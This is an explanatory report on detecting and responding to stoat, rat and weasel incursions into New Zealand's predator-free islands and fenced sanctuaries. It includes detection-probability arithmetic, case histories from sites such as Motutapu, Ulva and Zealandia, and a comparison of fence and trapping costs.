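Another trial used dead rats, which leave no trail. Dogs found every rat directly on their path, a third of those 10 m away and almost none at 20 m or more (Glen 2018, *I smell a rat!*). They effectively searched a strip about 17 m wide, so a team would have to walk about 600 m to cover each hectare. A living rat leaves a scent trail that a dog can cross at many points, which probably explains why the dogs at Maungatautari did so well over large areas. But the rats there were laboratory animals, and a wild rat may move quite differently.

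Dogs have also helped catch pests that had avoided traps. In May 2020, three stoats reached Motutapu Island, near Auckland. One avoided more than 600 traps until November 2021, according to Glen, Garvey and colleagues in *What can wildlife-detection dogs offer for managing small mammalian predators?*. A dog then found an area that the stoat had recently used, and staff set a trap there in an artificial den with scent and sound lures. The trap caught the stoat in less than a week.

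A dog can find a pest only if it searches the right place before the scent fades. In one experiment, the scent of female rats on sawdust lasted no more than a week outdoors. Handlers can also misread a dog's behaviour. Russell, Towns and Clout therefore suggest using satellite navigation to record the ground searched, so that teams can see which areas they have missed.

### DNA in water and soil

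Animals shed DNA in skin, hair and droppings, and laboratories can test water or soil for it. This environmental DNA, or eDNA, can reveal an animal that avoids every device. *Building an eDNA surveillance toolkit for invasive rodents on islands* (Piaggio, Gierus and colleagues, 2024) describes a new test for house mice that detected as few as 3.1 copies of a DNA fragment per reaction 95% of the time. It gave no positive results for blank samples or for DNA from five kinds of rat and 16 other vertebrates.

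That sensitivity was measured in a tube, using synthetic DNA and DNA from tissue. The chance of finding a mouse on an island also depends on whether its DNA gets into the sample. In a February 2025 release, the charity Island Conservation (2025) described trials on real islands as the "logical next step" for rodent eDNA and named pools of water, beach sand and spider webs as possible sources.

Researchers have also tested sampling rivers for the DNA of ship rats at very low densities in South Westland, according to *Advancing riverine eDNA sampling methodology for monitoring and surveillance*, a talk at the eDNA Conference. They examined how rain, distance from the source and the time a sampler spends in the river affect the amount of DNA collected. Predator Free NZ's *A cupful of water reveals native and pest species* reports that Wilderlab, a New Zealand laboratory, works with the Department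 of Conservation and Zero Invasive Predators to look for rats that survived an eradication. A river sample can cover a whole valley, but a positive result does not tell staff where to set a trap.

### The chance that a search finds a pest

Suppose that one device detects a pest with probability *p* on any night. The chance that it misses the pest is 1 − *p*. If *k* devices run for *n* nights and each has an independent chance, all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^(*kn*), so the chance that the search finds the pest is

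*S* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*kn*)

If ten snap traps each have a 1% chance of catching a rat on any night, the chance that they all miss it for 14 nights is 0.99^140, or about 24.5%, so they have about a 75% chance of catching it. A single chew card at the centre of the rat's range, with a 13% chance of detecting it each night, would have an 86% chance over the same period. Staff don't know where that centre is, so they need many devices.

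The formula assumes that each night is an independent chance, but a rat that avoids a trap on Monday will probably avoid it on Tuesday. If one rat in five never enters any trap, the same ten traps would find a rat with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.755, or about 60%, and leaving them out longer could never raise that above 80%. A different tool can remove this limit if the rats that avoid traps respond to it. The poisoned peanut butter on Motuhoropapa worked this way.

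### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds nothing makes it more likely that no pest is there. How much more likely depends on the power of the search and on how confident staff were beforehand. Let *a* be their earlier confidence that the refuge is clear. By Bayes' rule, their confidence after an unsuccessful search is

*C* = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *S*))

If 50 of 100 refuges have a rat, the ten traps find nothing in the 50 clear refuges and miss the rat in about 12 of the others. Of the 62 refuges with empty traps, 50 are clear, so confidence that such a refuge is clear rises from 50% to about 80%. A second fortnight without a catch raises it to 94%, and a third to nearly 99%, again assuming that no rat is trap-shy. If one rat in five is trap-shy, traps alone can't raise confidence above 83%.

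The first figure, *a*, is partly a judgement, which managers may base on the results of similar eradications or on how thoroughly they spread the bait. Mackenzie and colleagues try starting values of 65% and 85% for a planned eradication over 1,475 ha of Wellington. To reach 95% confidence from 65%, managers would need about 3.2 chew cards per hectare for 14 nights, or half as many for 28. Because rats differ so much, the plausible range around 3.2 runs from 1.7 to 10.4. Starting from 85%, managers would need about 2.1 cards per hectare for 14 nights.

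### When to declare a refuge clear

The 95% level is a choice, and it should depend on how much harm a missed pest would do. In the example with ten traps, the second fortnight has about a 15% chance of finding a rat that the first missed. The third has about a 4% chance, and the fourth about 1%. If overlooking a rat would cost 50 times as much as a fortnight of searching, the third fortnight is worth doing and the fourth is not. Managers of an island with the last population of a rare bird should search for longer.

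Managers have sometimes accepted much weaker evidence. Russell, Towns and Clout found ten responses to incursions in which staff assumed success only because they saw no further sign of the pest. Rats were found again on two of those islands within three years. New rats may have landed, or the old ones may have avoided detection.

The campaign against mongooses on the Japanese island of Amami Oshima has been far more cautious. About 30,000 traps caught 946 mongooses in 2008 and one in 2018. Over the same period, dog teams tracked another 102 to their dens. By 2021, managers had run more than four million further trap-nights and 260,000 camera-days without finding a mongoose, and they still planned more monitoring to confirm eradication.

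Having different teams search the same area also shows how thorough each search is. When people cleared possums from Kapiti Island, three dog teams searched each block independently. None found a possum in a block that another team had already covered, which suggests that one pass found nearly all the possums. On Great Mercury Island, a dog helped confirm that a response to a rat had succeeded, partly because the dog covered more ground than the fixed devices.

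A declaration that an island is pest-free also becomes less reliable over time. If one new stoat arrives every two years, as on Motutapere, 95% confidence that there are no stoats would fall to about 74% after six months without a check. Russell, Towns and Clout recommend surveillance at least once a year and preferably every six months, because rats take about two years to spread across an island. Staff on Ulva Island, where rats arrive about once a year, check their devices monthly.

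### False alarms

Weather can spring a trap and birds can take bait, so many apparent signs of a rat are false. Even a fairly reliable detection network produces mostly false alarms when pests are rare. Suppose an island has a 2% chance of having a rat in any month, and its network detects 75% of rats and gives a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. After an alarm, the chance that a rat is there is only about 23%.

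To narrow this down, staff can photograph tracks and tooth marks for other experts, and store droppings in ethanol so that a laboratory can extract DNA. The shape of droppings can also help. If *L* is the length and *W* the width in millimetres, an average of 100*L*/*W*³ below 20 over five or more droppings indicates Norway rats with 95% confidence. Droppings 15 mm long and 5 mm wide, for example, give 12.

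Dogs are a useful second check because they rarely give false alarms. In 2018 a dog team confirmed that a Norway rat was on Motutapu and showed staff where to put the traps. Dogs cannot tell how old droppings are, so staff remove any they find and treat later ones at the same spot as fresh. Researchers testing dogs on possum droppings did the same, and the New Zealand Institute for Bioeconomy Science's *Detection probabilities for possum scat detection dogs* (2026) says its detection estimates may be low as a result.

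Some signs of a pest are never confirmed. Six years after managers eradicated kiore from Kapiti, somebody found what seemed to be kiore droppings. Russell, Towns and Clout class such cases as "incidents", separate from confirmed incursions. This keeps doubtful evidence on record without counting every sprung trap as a rat.

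## What happens after an incursion is found

When staff confirm that a pest is inside a refuge, they start an incursion response, which may last from a few days to well over a year. They confirm the species, look for the way it got in, set more traps, bring in dogs, keep searching after the first catch and finally declare the refuge clear. These steps often overlap. If the first sign is a dead rat in a trap, the whole response is a search for any other rats.

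### From the first sign to the all-clear

On 1 October 2018, during a yearly pest audit, Zealandia's staff found the footprints of a mustelid, probably a weasel, in a tracking tunnel. According to Scoop's *Mammal tracks trigger ZEALANDIA incursion response* (2018), they spent a day checking the fence for breaches and put out cameras to learn more about the animal. Staff and volunteers then laid traps and tunnels across the sanctuary, with help from DOC, the regional council and Predator Free Wellington.

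Droppings can reveal more than footprints because they contain DNA. When a stoat reached Te Kākahu / Chalky Island in Fiordland in 2022, dog teams collected its droppings, and DNA tests indicated a single male, according to Scoop's *Persistence Pays Off With Te Kākahu-O-Tamatea Stoat Caught*. A lone male cannot breed, so staff had more time to catch it. Laboratories can also compare DNA from droppings with a trapped stoat's to check whether it is the one staff were hunting.

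Staff at a fenced site look for the entry point early because an open gap may let in more animals, but they often fail to find it. After a weasel died in a trap at Zealandia in August 2024, the sanctuary's chief executive, Danielle Shanahan, told 1News that working out its route was "incredibly challenging" (*Dead weasel found inside Zealandia wildlife sanctuary*, 2024). She said a weasel can get through a hole slightly bigger than a thumb, and a falcon might have dropped this one inside. Islands have no fence to repair, but staff there still try to work out where the animal came from, since others may follow.

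Staff put the extra traps where they have seen signs of the animal or where dogs have found dens and fresh droppings. The traps have to suit the species, because weasels, for example, are so light that they may not set off a trap made for rats or stoats. If an animal keeps avoiding traps, staff may turn to poison, which is a risk to birds. On Ulva Island in 2015, they put pellets out at dusk and collected them at dawn, so that birds active by day would not eat them.

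### The race against the first litter

Staff need to remove the arrivals before they breed, and how long they have depends on the species and sex. A female Norway rat has an average of five litters a year, each of six to eight young, according to the Department of Conservation's *Ulva Island Rat Eradication Monitoring Plan*. Pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the young stay in the nest for about four weeks more. If a pregnant rat lands, staff have between four and seven weeks before her young start moving around the island. Killing her in that time will usually end the incursion. A pair of rats can become about 16 in a little over three months, before any of their young have bred.

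Monthly checks use up a large part of this time. If a rat leaves its first sign on a random day of the month, staff will find it two weeks later on average, and sometimes four weeks later. By then, the young may have left the nest.

A female stoat nearly always arrives pregnant and gives birth in spring, so staff have most of a year to remove her before the young are born if she lands in January, but only a few weeks if she lands in September. A male on his own can't breed, so there is no such deadline, but he goes on killing birds while he is alive.

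A female stoat evidently gave birth at Shakespear, the fenced peninsula north of Auckland, while people were trying to catch her. Veale reports in *Recent Stoat Incursions in the Hauraki Gulf* that people recorded her inside the park in 2020 but could not catch her. In January 2021 traps caught two young stoats, a male and a female. Auckland Council tried cameras, dogs and DNA tests, and rangers sometimes watched the cameras live at night so that they could respond at once.

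In May a female went into a live trap of a 1970s design. Within a day a male entered the same trap, and another stoat followed a few days later. Cameras showed stoats coming close while one was inside, probably because they could hear and smell their captured siblings. The traps caught at least eight stoats. DNA from droppings pointed to one more male, which nobody caught, but months then passed with no sign of him. One litter had therefore increased the number of stoats to hunt from one to nine or more. The park held little spotted kiwi, tīeke and newly released hihi, all vulnerable to stoats. The council's team stopped the family from becoming a lasting population without poisoning the whole site again.

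### Weasels at Zealandia

The weasel that left the footprints in 2018 had probably arrived within the previous three months, because a dog trained to find mustelids had searched the valley in late June and found nothing, though the dog may have missed it. Zealandia's traps are next known to have killed one weasel in 2019, one in October 2023 and one in August 2024.

During a storm in May 2025 a tree fell on the fence at the Zealandia eco-sanctuary, and staff set traps inside in case anything had got through. On Saturday 7 June a visitor noticed a dead weasel in one of them. Staff found another in the same trap on Sunday, a third elsewhere on Monday and a fourth on Tuesday, as RNZ reported in *Bodies of four weasels found inside Zealandia eco-sanctuary* (2025). They later found a fifth in a trap.

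Nobody knows how the weasels got in. Jo Ledington, who manages conservation at Zealandia, did not think they had been inside for long. The bodies were fresh, staff had recently checked the traps, and no weasel had appeared on the cameras or tracking tunnels put out after the tree fell. But if the weasels came through the hole the tree made, they had been inside for at least one week and perhaps five weeks. So either they used a different hole, or the devices missed all five weasels for some time.

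Staff and volunteers spent hundreds of hours on the response. In August a dog called Wero searched key parts of the valley for two days and found nothing, and Zealandia declared itself free of weasels, according to RNZ's *Zealandia celebrates once again being weasel-free* (2025). Staff found no evidence that the weasels had killed any wildlife. Shanahan pointed out that most species were not nesting at the time.

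### Stoats on Te Kākahu and Ōruawairua

Te Kākahu had been free of predators since 1999 and held kākāpō, mohua, tīeke and a skink found nowhere else. Staff identified a stoat there in August 2022. Several cameras filmed it inspecting traps and walking away. The team kept changing its traps and lures, and one of the traps killed the stoat in April 2023. By then dogs had found droppings on nearby Passage Island, which suggested that another male was there, so the response continued.

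The stoat on Ōruawairua / Blumine Island in the Marlborough Sounds was far less trouble. A camera photographed it in July 2025, but staff checked the pictures only once a month and did not see it until mid-August. Rangers then checked the permanent traps and found the stoat already dead in one, according to the Department of Conservation's *Stoat intruder caught on predator-free Ōruawairua/Blumine Island* (2025). It had probably swum 400 m from Arapaoa Island. Staff added cameras and tracking tunnels and arranged for a dog to search for a second stoat. The island holds kākāriki karaka, a parakeet that survives at only five sites in the wild and nests in tree holes that a stoat can enter.

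Luck played a part here. The picture sat on a memory card for several weeks while nobody knew a stoat was on the island, and if the stoat had avoided traps as the Te Kākahu stoat did, the hunt would have started a month late.

### Three stoats on Motutapu

The stoat hunt on the joined islands of Motutapu and Rangitoto lasted almost two years. In April 2020 dogs found signs of a stoat on Motukorea / Browns Island, 2.6 km away. It was living in the cliffs, eating pigeons and showing little interest in traps. Auckland Council put out poisoned meat, an animal ate some of it, and by mid-May the signs had stopped. The Department of Conservation's *Stoat suspected on pest-free Motutapu Island* (2020) reports that on 20 May a ranger servicing surveillance devices on Motutapu found stoat footprints. The stoat had most likely swum across.

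On 25 September a trap near the Rangitoto wharf killed a male stoat. A dog search in early October found no further sign of stoats, and the Department of Conservation ended the response, according to its *Stoat incursion response underway on pest free Motutapu Island*. Veale writes that some people were suspicious, because the dead stoat had gone into an ordinary trap with ordinary bait, about 8 km from where a stoat had avoided traps for months. Within weeks a stoat was killing rare birds again.

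In January 2021 a trap close to the original footprints caught a second male, but the killing went on. That May, the Department of Conservation (2021) reported 460 traps on the islands and thought two stoats remained. Ngāi Tai ki Tāmaki, the iwi that works with the department there, placed a rāhui (a temporary ban) on Motutapu, closing the island and its campground to visitors. It was meant to last 30 days but lasted about a year.

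The third male died in November 2021, in the artificial den described earlier. DOC's trapper built it out of driftwood and put in bedding that smelled of a female stoat, along with meat and an infertile penguin egg. A speaker played the cries of young stoats, which Veale had recorded from a captive litter. An adult male would take those cries as a sign of young females ready to mate. DNA matched the dead stoat to droppings that dogs had found earlier.

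DNA also suggested the three males were unrelated, so each had probably swum to the islands separately. Staff never found the fourth stoat they suspected in May 2021. It may have died, left, or never existed.

A dog checked the islands four times between November 2021 and April 2022 before DOC closed the response for good. The response cost an estimated NZ$300,000 to NZ$350,000, or more than NZ$100,000 per stoat, according to 1News' *Motutapu, Rangitoto islands 'stoat-free' after 2-year invasion* (2022). Three shore plovers, a species with about 250 birds left, died at night while sitting on their eggs. Staff moved the ten left on the island into captivity or another sanctuary, and about six had returned by May 2022. The total number of birds killed is unknown.

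Motutapu's other recent stoat was much easier to deal with. In March 2018 a ranger found it dead in a trap (RNZ, *Stoat caught on pest-free island*, 2018).

A Norway rat that appeared on Motutapu in late April 2024 was about as hard to catch as the stoats. It ignored every trap, along with peanut butter, rat bedding and recordings of other rats. Staff tracked it with about 50 cameras, including two thermal cameras that sent alerts, and found that it travelled 5.8 km from what seemed to be its nest site. They used the footage to decide where to put poison. The cameras filmed the rat carrying bait away over four days in August, and it did not appear again after 8 August. A dog swept the island in late September and found nothing, so DOC declared the rat dead without finding a body (Department of Conservation, *Auckland’s Motutapu pest free once again*, 2024).

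### How rats retook Ulva Island

Ulva Island lies 780 m from Stewart Island, which has rats. Rats reached Ulva more than 20 times between 1997 and 2022, and staff stopped most of them, according to the Department of Conservation's *DOC consults on plans to deal with Ulva Island rat invasion* (2022). Staff failed twice. In one case, rats that arrived in 2010 bred, and DOC had to poison the whole island in 2011.

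The other failure began when Stewart Island's forests fruited and seeded heavily in 2021 and 2022. Rat numbers rose there, and more rats swam to Ulva. Staff detected one in February 2022, though the monitoring plan dates the invasion to 2021. Traps failed to catch a breeding pair. In late April and early May staff laid brodifacoum pellets by hand, but the rats did not eat enough of them, most likely because the forest was full of fruit (Wilderness, *Rats outwit eradication efforts on Ulva Island*). By then the rats had spread too widely for traps, dogs and hand-laid bait to remove them, and DOC gave up in May.

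The rats remained on the island for more than a year while DOC consulted the local community and planned a new eradication. In the winter of 2023, helicopters dropped three tonnes of brodifacoum bait in two rounds. McDonald gives the cost as NZ$250,000 in *Doc poison bait drop on Ulva Island completed*. That is less than the hunt for three stoats on Motutapu cost, but it leaves out the failed response, the planning and the new surveillance network.

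It also leaves out the harm to birds. In the 2011 poisoning, weka sightings fell by 51% and the robin population fell by 31.5%. DOC's specialists warned that the 2023 repeat could kill up to 90% of Ulva's weka. The Department decided beforehand not to move any to safety, because weka of the same genetic type live on nearby islands. Local Māori also banned fishing within 1 km of the shore until tests showed that the seafood was clear of poison. Every sample was clear within 241 days of the 2011 operation. In November 2024, more than a year after the 2023 operation, a laboratory still found traces in blue cod liver, but none in the fish's flesh or in mussels.

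On Ulva, DOC planned to decide after four months, rather than the usual two years, whether the eradication had worked. Rats arrive there so often that after a longer wait nobody could easily tell whether a rat was a survivor or a newcomer. To make up for the shorter wait, staff installed 56 cameras around the coast and 301 traps, and arranged two rounds of dog searches.

### Ulva since the new eradication

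In February 2024 staff found a dead rat in a trap on Ulva Island. The Department of Conservation's *Rat found on Ulva Island triggers response* (2025) reports that DNA showed it was not a survivor of the poisoning. To look for a second rat, staff checked more than 225,000 camera images, made over 2,750 trap checks and walked more than 110 km of trap lines in about five weeks, according to the department's *Ulva Island rodent free once more* (2024). They found nothing and returned to normal surveillance. Another dead rat turned up on 13 January 2025, and this time the cameras then recorded more rat activity.

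In January 2026 another dead rat turned up in a trap. Staff searched with a dog for about two months and wound the response down in early March. On 13 March a camera with image-recognition software detected a live rat near the eastern end of the island. The Department of Conservation's *Rat detections on predator free island highlights importance of biosecurity network* (2026) reports that by 2 April staff had trapped two rats and were still checking every trap weekly, reviewing camera footage, and keeping bait stations open and a dog on hand.

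The Department treats the March rats as a second incursion and as evidence that the new network works, because finding a new arrival used to take up to four weeks. That is fair if the rats had just landed. At one or two arrivals a year, the chance of a new rat landing within any eight weeks is about one in five, so a second incursion so soon is quite possible. But the rats might have been there since January, in which case the cameras and the dog missed them for two months.

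### The incursions compared

Nobody saw any of these animals arrive, so the times to detection are rough limits where anything is known at all.

| Incursion | Likely arrival to detection | Detection to removal | Native animals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel, Zealandia, 2018 | Up to about 3 months | Not reported | None reported |
| Three stoats, Motutapu, 2020–21 | Days, if the first came from Motukorea | About 4, 8 and 18 months after the first footprints | At least 3 shore plovers, and other birds |
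| Stoat family, Shakespear, 2020–21 | Unknown | At least 7 months; one male never caught | Not reported |
| Rats, Ulva, 2022 | Unknown; possibly months | Response failed in 3 months; island poisoned after about 18 | Not counted |
| Stoat, Te Kākahu, 2022–23 | Unknown | 8 months | Not reported |
| Rat, Ulva, February 2024 | Unknown | Dead when found | None reported |
| Rat, Motutapu, 2024 | Unknown | More than 3 months | None reported |
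| Weasel, Zealandia, August 2024 | Unknown | Dead when found | None reported |
| Five weasels, Zealandia, 2025 | 1 to 5 weeks, if they came in with the tree | Dead when found | No evidence of any |
| Stoat, Ōruawairua, 2025 | Unknown; staff saw the picture weeks after it was taken | Dead when staff checked the traps | None reported |
| Rat, Ulva, January 2026 | Unknown | Dead when found | None reported |
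| Rats, Ulva, March 2026 | Unknown | Two caught within 20 days; search still running on 2 April | None reported |

Where the table has "none reported", staff may not have looked, or may have had no way of telling, because a rat that eats eggs and insects leaves little evidence.

### Why some hunts last days and others months

Most incursions that ended quickly did so because the animal walked into a trap that was already there, so staff discovered and removed it at the same time. In the slow cases, the first sign was a footprint, a dropping or a picture, which means the animal was alive and had probably passed some traps without entering. The animals that staff have to hunt are therefore mostly the ones that avoid traps, and adding more of the same traps does little. On Motutapu, the number of traps rose from 460 to more than 600 while the last stoat remained free.

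A change of method usually ended these hunts. On Motutapu, a false den worked for the stoat and poison for the rat, and at Shakespear, a live trap with a sibling in it worked. Staff could probably shorten some hunts by switching tools after a few weeks without a catch. Poison does not always work, as on Ulva in 2022, when the rats had plenty of fruit to eat.

Some animals that staff first detected from signs were still easy to catch. On Te Haupa / Saddle Island in April 2024, dogs found a Norway rat's burrow. Staff set traps on a Friday and caught one rat on the Monday and another soon after, according to Scoop's *DOC Response To Pest Incursion On Te Haupa/Saddle Island In Full Swing*.

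The success of a long hunt also depends on whether the animal can breed. The stoat on Te Kākahu and all three on Motutapu were male, so hunts of eight and eighteen months could still succeed. If one of the Motutapu stoats had been female, she would probably have given birth in the spring of 2020, only a few months into the hunt. On Ulva in 2022 there was a breeding pair, and even a three-month hunt took too long.

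### Stopping too soon

Two of these responses ended shortly before staff found another animal. On Motutapu in October 2020, DOC stopped after a single clear dog search, about two weeks after the catch. On Ulva in 2026 it waited about two months. The later Motutapu response, with four dog checks over five months, is a better model, but it is expensive, and restarting a response may be cheaper if staff detect the next sign quickly. In Orkney, Scotland, staff caught a lone stoat on the island of Rousay after a six-month hunt, for which the local eradication project received an extra £150,000. They plan to keep monitoring for two years, The Orcadian reports in *Stoat that fuelled £150k Rousay hunt captured*.

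In 2015, a camera on Ulva Island filmed a rat eating poison. After more than a week without a sighting, Pete McClelland, the eradication specialist hunting it, said the rat was likely to be dead but that nobody could be sure without the body. Staff went on checking for another month, and two dogs were to follow in December, according to the Department of Conservation's *Ulva Island rat may be dead* (2015).

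### Incursions that nobody finds

These cases are all incursions that somebody noticed and publicised. They exclude animals that landed, found no mate and died, and those that swam away again, which makes arrivals look rarer and more dangerous than they are. They also exclude animals that are still at large and undetected, which makes surveillance look faster than it is.

The five Zealandia weasels give some idea of how large the gap might be. Traps caught all five, and the cameras and tracking tunnels detected none. With a 45% chance of detecting each weasel, those devices would have missed all five only about one time in 20, so the true chance was probably lower, unless the weasels had been inside only a day or two. A weasel that avoided the traps would probably have gone unnoticed.

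Refuges that search harder report more incursions. Staff on Ulva check 301 traps and 56 cameras and have found rats in each of the last three years. An island where staff look only twice a year may have as many arrivals but report none until the rats have bred.

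## What a refuge costs to build and to keep

A refuge needs a large sum at the start, for the eradication and any fence, and then money every year for repairs, traps, and staff to check the traps and cameras. If it has a fence, its managers also have to save to replace it when it wears out. Much of the argument over whether fences are worth the money has gone wrong because people have compared a one-off cost with a yearly one.

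All sums are in New Zealand dollars of the year they refer to, so the older ones would be a good deal higher in today's dollars.

### Fence length and area

Builders charge for a fence by its length, but its benefit depends on the area inside. The shortest fence around a given area is a circle, which needs about 354√*A* metres of fence for *A* hectares, or 354/√*A* metres per hectare. A circular site four times as large needs only twice as much fence, so each hectare costs half as much to enclose.

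*Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand's terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?* (Scofield, Cullen and Wang, 2011) lists the length, area and building cost of 15 finished fences and three planned ones. The table shows per-hectare figures calculated for five of the finished fences.

| Site | Fence (km) | Area (ha) | Fence per ha (m) | If the site were a circle (m) | Building cost | Cost per ha |
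|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riccarton Bush | 1.1 | 7.7 | 143 | 128 | $0.2m | $26,000 |
| Karori (now Zealandia) | 8.6 | 252 | 34 | 22 | $2.2m | $8,700 |
| Orokonui | 8.7 | 307 | 28 | 20 | $2.2m | $7,200 |
| Maungatautari | 47 | 3,363 | 14 | 6 | $14m | $4,200 |
| Tāwharanui (peninsula) | 2.5 | 588 | 4 | | $0.6m | $1,000 |

Other sources give Zealandia's area as 225 ha, which would mean 38 m of fence per hectare. The price per kilometre varied much less than the price per hectare. Twelve of the 15 finished fences cost between about $180,000 and $300,000 a kilometre, so most of the difference in price per hectare between Riccarton Bush and Maungatautari comes from their size.

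The cost of a fence also depends on the shape of the area it encloses. A circular fence around 3,363 ha would be about 21 km long, but the one at Maungatautari is more than twice that, presumably because it follows an irregular forest edge. Tāwharanui was cheap to fence because the sea forms most of its boundary, but as a result its managers later spend more on traps and searches.

Only the fence gets cheaper per hectare as a site grows. If managers want one detection device per hectare, a site ten times as large needs ten times as many devices and ten times as much walking to check them.

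### The figure of $3,365 a hectare

Scofield, who questioned whether the fences keep predators out, wrote the 2011 paper with two economists from Lincoln University. In January 2007 they sent a questionnaire to 15 organisations that ran fenced sanctuaries. Twelve replied, and the researchers found public documents for two more. Few could answer the questions about depreciation, maintenance or total cost, even though the fences would need upkeep for ever.

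Scofield and colleagues concluded that many fenced sanctuaries were little more than "expensive zoos", and that the money would do more good on islands or in larger unfenced forests. Their main evidence was a cost of $3,365 for each hectare protected, which they compared with the yearly cost of controlling predators without a fence. Trapping and poisoning to protect the kōkako, a threatened forest bird, cost $115 to $155 per hectare per year, and other unfenced projects cost $11 to $96. They described the fences as 10 to 100 times as expensive.

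But $3,365 per hectare is the building cost, $24 million, divided by 7,133 ha. Managers pay it once and the fence lasts for decades, so it isn't comparable with a yearly figure. The mistake is odd because the same paper criticizes an earlier study for not converting 25 years of costs into present values.

The paper's figures allow a fairer comparison. The Karori trust expected its fence to last 25 years and depreciated it by $91,617 a year, or $10,653 per kilometre. Scofield and colleagues used this to estimate depreciation of about $880,000 a year for all the fences. They estimated maintenance at about $193,000 a year by scaling up Karori's $20,000. The total is $1.07 million a year, or about $150 per hectare.

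The inputs do not quite match, because the $24 million and the 7,133 ha cover only the 15 finished fences, while the $880,000 a year is supposed to cover all 18. Spreading the $24 million over 25 years gives $960,000 a year, which raises the total to about $160 per hectare a year. Keeping the $880,000 and adding the land at the three planned sites lowers it to about $130. Either way, a fenced hectare cost about as much per year as a hectare of kōkako forest, and 1.5 to 14 times as much as a hectare in the other unfenced projects.

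Islands remain much cheaper. Looking after Te Hauturu-o-Toi / Little Barrier Island cost $29 per hectare per year, about a fifth of the fenced figure. Some islands cost more, though. The 2023 bait drop on Ulva cost about $970 per hectare and came 12 years after the previous one. If rats re-established every 12 years, poisoning would cost about $80 per hectare per year, before any traps, cameras or dogs.

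### What the yearly figure leaves out

The figure of $150 is too low, because Karori's $20,000 for maintenance covered only materials. It left out storm damage and the labour of walking the fence, checking tracking tunnels and hunting weasels. The unfenced figures are for whole programmes of trapping and poisoning, so they probably include wages.

Depreciation also leaves out what the money spent at the start could have earned elsewhere. If that return is 5% a year, recovering $24 million over 25 years takes about $1.7 million a year, which raises the fenced figure from about $160 to about $265 per hectare.

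Karori's whole budget for 2006 was $1.2 million, or about $4,760 per hectare. This is more than the $3,365 that the paper mistook for a yearly cost, so its mistaken comparison is about right for this one small urban sanctuary. Much of Karori's budget must have gone on visitors, though. It had 89,000 visitors in the year to June 2011.

The average also combines peninsula fences with fences that form a complete loop. The peninsula fences at Tāwharanui and Cape Kidnappers, which pests can get around, account for 39% of the protected land but only 13% of the building cost. The ten finished fences that form a complete loop cost about $4,850 per hectare to build, 44% more than the average.

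### The 2012 reply

Innes, Lee and colleagues (2012) replied in defence of the sanctuaries in *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand’s biodiversity*. Several of them had worked on the fences or studied the groups that ran them. They accepted that fences can reasonably be called expensive and that islands are cheaper to maintain and less prone to reinvasion. They did not recalculate the $3,365 figure, which was the weakest part of the case against the sanctuaries.

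They argued instead that the alternatives were less available than they seemed. DOC had already cleared most of the islands that were large enough and far enough offshore. Islands also lack most of the mainland's habitats. Of the 100 types of land environment in a national classification, 75 do not occur on any island in areas larger than 100 ha.

Scofield and colleagues complained that the Government gave $5.5 million towards the Maungatautari fence in 2006 while DOC could not find the money for a large rat-free island in Golden Bay. Innes and colleagues could find no such island. They thought Scofield and colleagues might have meant Puangiangi, but that island covers 69 ha, lies outside Golden Bay and already had legal protection.

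Their other argument about money was that fenced sanctuaries bring in funds that conservation would not otherwise get, from businesses, local communities and councils. If so, spending on a fence does not take money away from protecting kōkako. This is partly true. Three of the 15 finished fences had no public funding, including the $2.5 million one at Cape Kidnappers. But the other 12, which accounted for 87% of the total building cost, had at least some public money, and some of that came from DOC or from national grant funds that an unfenced project could also have applied to.

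The two sides disagreed most about what the money was for. Scofield and colleagues wanted to save species from extinction as cheaply as possible. Innes and colleagues also valued whole ecosystems, and sanctuaries where schoolchildren can see them. They said only that the central question, whether having fewer pests inside a fence is worth the extra cost, needed more study. The two papers also disagreed about how much the fences had done for wildlife.

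### Fence, leaky fence or traps

*Pest fencing or pest trapping* (Norbury, Hutcheon and colleagues, 2014) used data from two large predator-control programmes run by the Department of Conservation to model the costs of fencing and trapping over 50 years, discounting later spending. It then adjusted the costs for how well each method reduced predators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Effectiveness | Best value for areas of |
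|---|---|---|
| Fence that excludes all mammals | 1.0 | Less than about 1 ha |
| Cheaper "leaky" fence | 0.9 | 1 to 219 ha |
| Trapping without a fence | 0.6 | More than 219 ha |

Although the geometry favours fencing large areas, trapping has a boundary cost too. The model includes a band of traps 1,500 m wide around the site to catch incoming predators, and for a small site that band covers far more land than the site itself.

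Suppose managers set traps at the model's density, 0.2 per hectare, throughout a circular site and its band, and spend the model's $300 a year on each trap. A 1 ha site needs traps over about 760 ha, which costs about $46,000 a year. A 219 ha site needs them over about 1,700 ha, which costs about $470 a year per protected hectare. For a site as large as Maungatautari, the cost falls to about $130 per protected hectare. So the cost per hectare falls with size for trapping as well as fencing, and it falls faster for trapping.

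The best-value method therefore depends heavily on the width of the band and the price of a trap. When Norbury and colleagues cut the band to 500 m, or the yearly cost of a trap to $100, trapping became the best value for anything larger than 11 to 15 ha. Changing the effectiveness scores did not alter the order of the methods, but lowering the leaky fence's score to 0.8, or raising trapping's to 0.7, shrank the range of areas in which the leaky fence was the best value by about 90 ha.

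In this model, fenced sanctuaries were not the cheapest way to reduce predators at any size. Norbury and colleagues say their results support the criticism that exclusion fences are generally poor value. They make an exception for native species so sensitive to predators that only exclusion fences have protected them adequately on the mainland.

That exception covers much of what the fenced sanctuaries are for. The model treats an effectiveness of 0.6 as 60% of the benefit. This may be reasonable for kiwi, but tīeke may get no benefit at that effectiveness. Attempts to return tīeke and hihi to unfenced sanctuaries have failed, at least partly because of predators, according to Innes and colleagues. Such birds need either an exclusion fence or a predator-free island.

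### What sanctuaries spend now

Recent figures from two large sanctuaries include the wages that the 2011 estimate left out. According to Te Awamutu News' *Sanctuary battles back* (2025), Maungatautari costs $5,000 a day to run, which is about $1.8 million a year.

Brook Waimārama, a sanctuary in a forested valley near Nelson, was one of the three sites still being planned in the 2011 list. It is now fenced and covers 690 ha. Brook Waimārama Sanctuary Trust's *Annual report for the year ending 30 June 2025* (2025) gives total spending of $1.69 million before depreciation. This includes the costs of a campground that the trust began running in June 2024. Excluding the costs labelled as the campground's, spending was about $1.2 million.

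| Sanctuary | Year | Area (ha) | Spending per year | Per ha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karori (now Zealandia) | 2006 | 252 | $1.2m | $4,760 |
| Brook Waimārama | 2024/25 | 690 | $1.2m | $1,740 |
| Maungatautari | 2025 | 3,363 | $1.8m | $540 |

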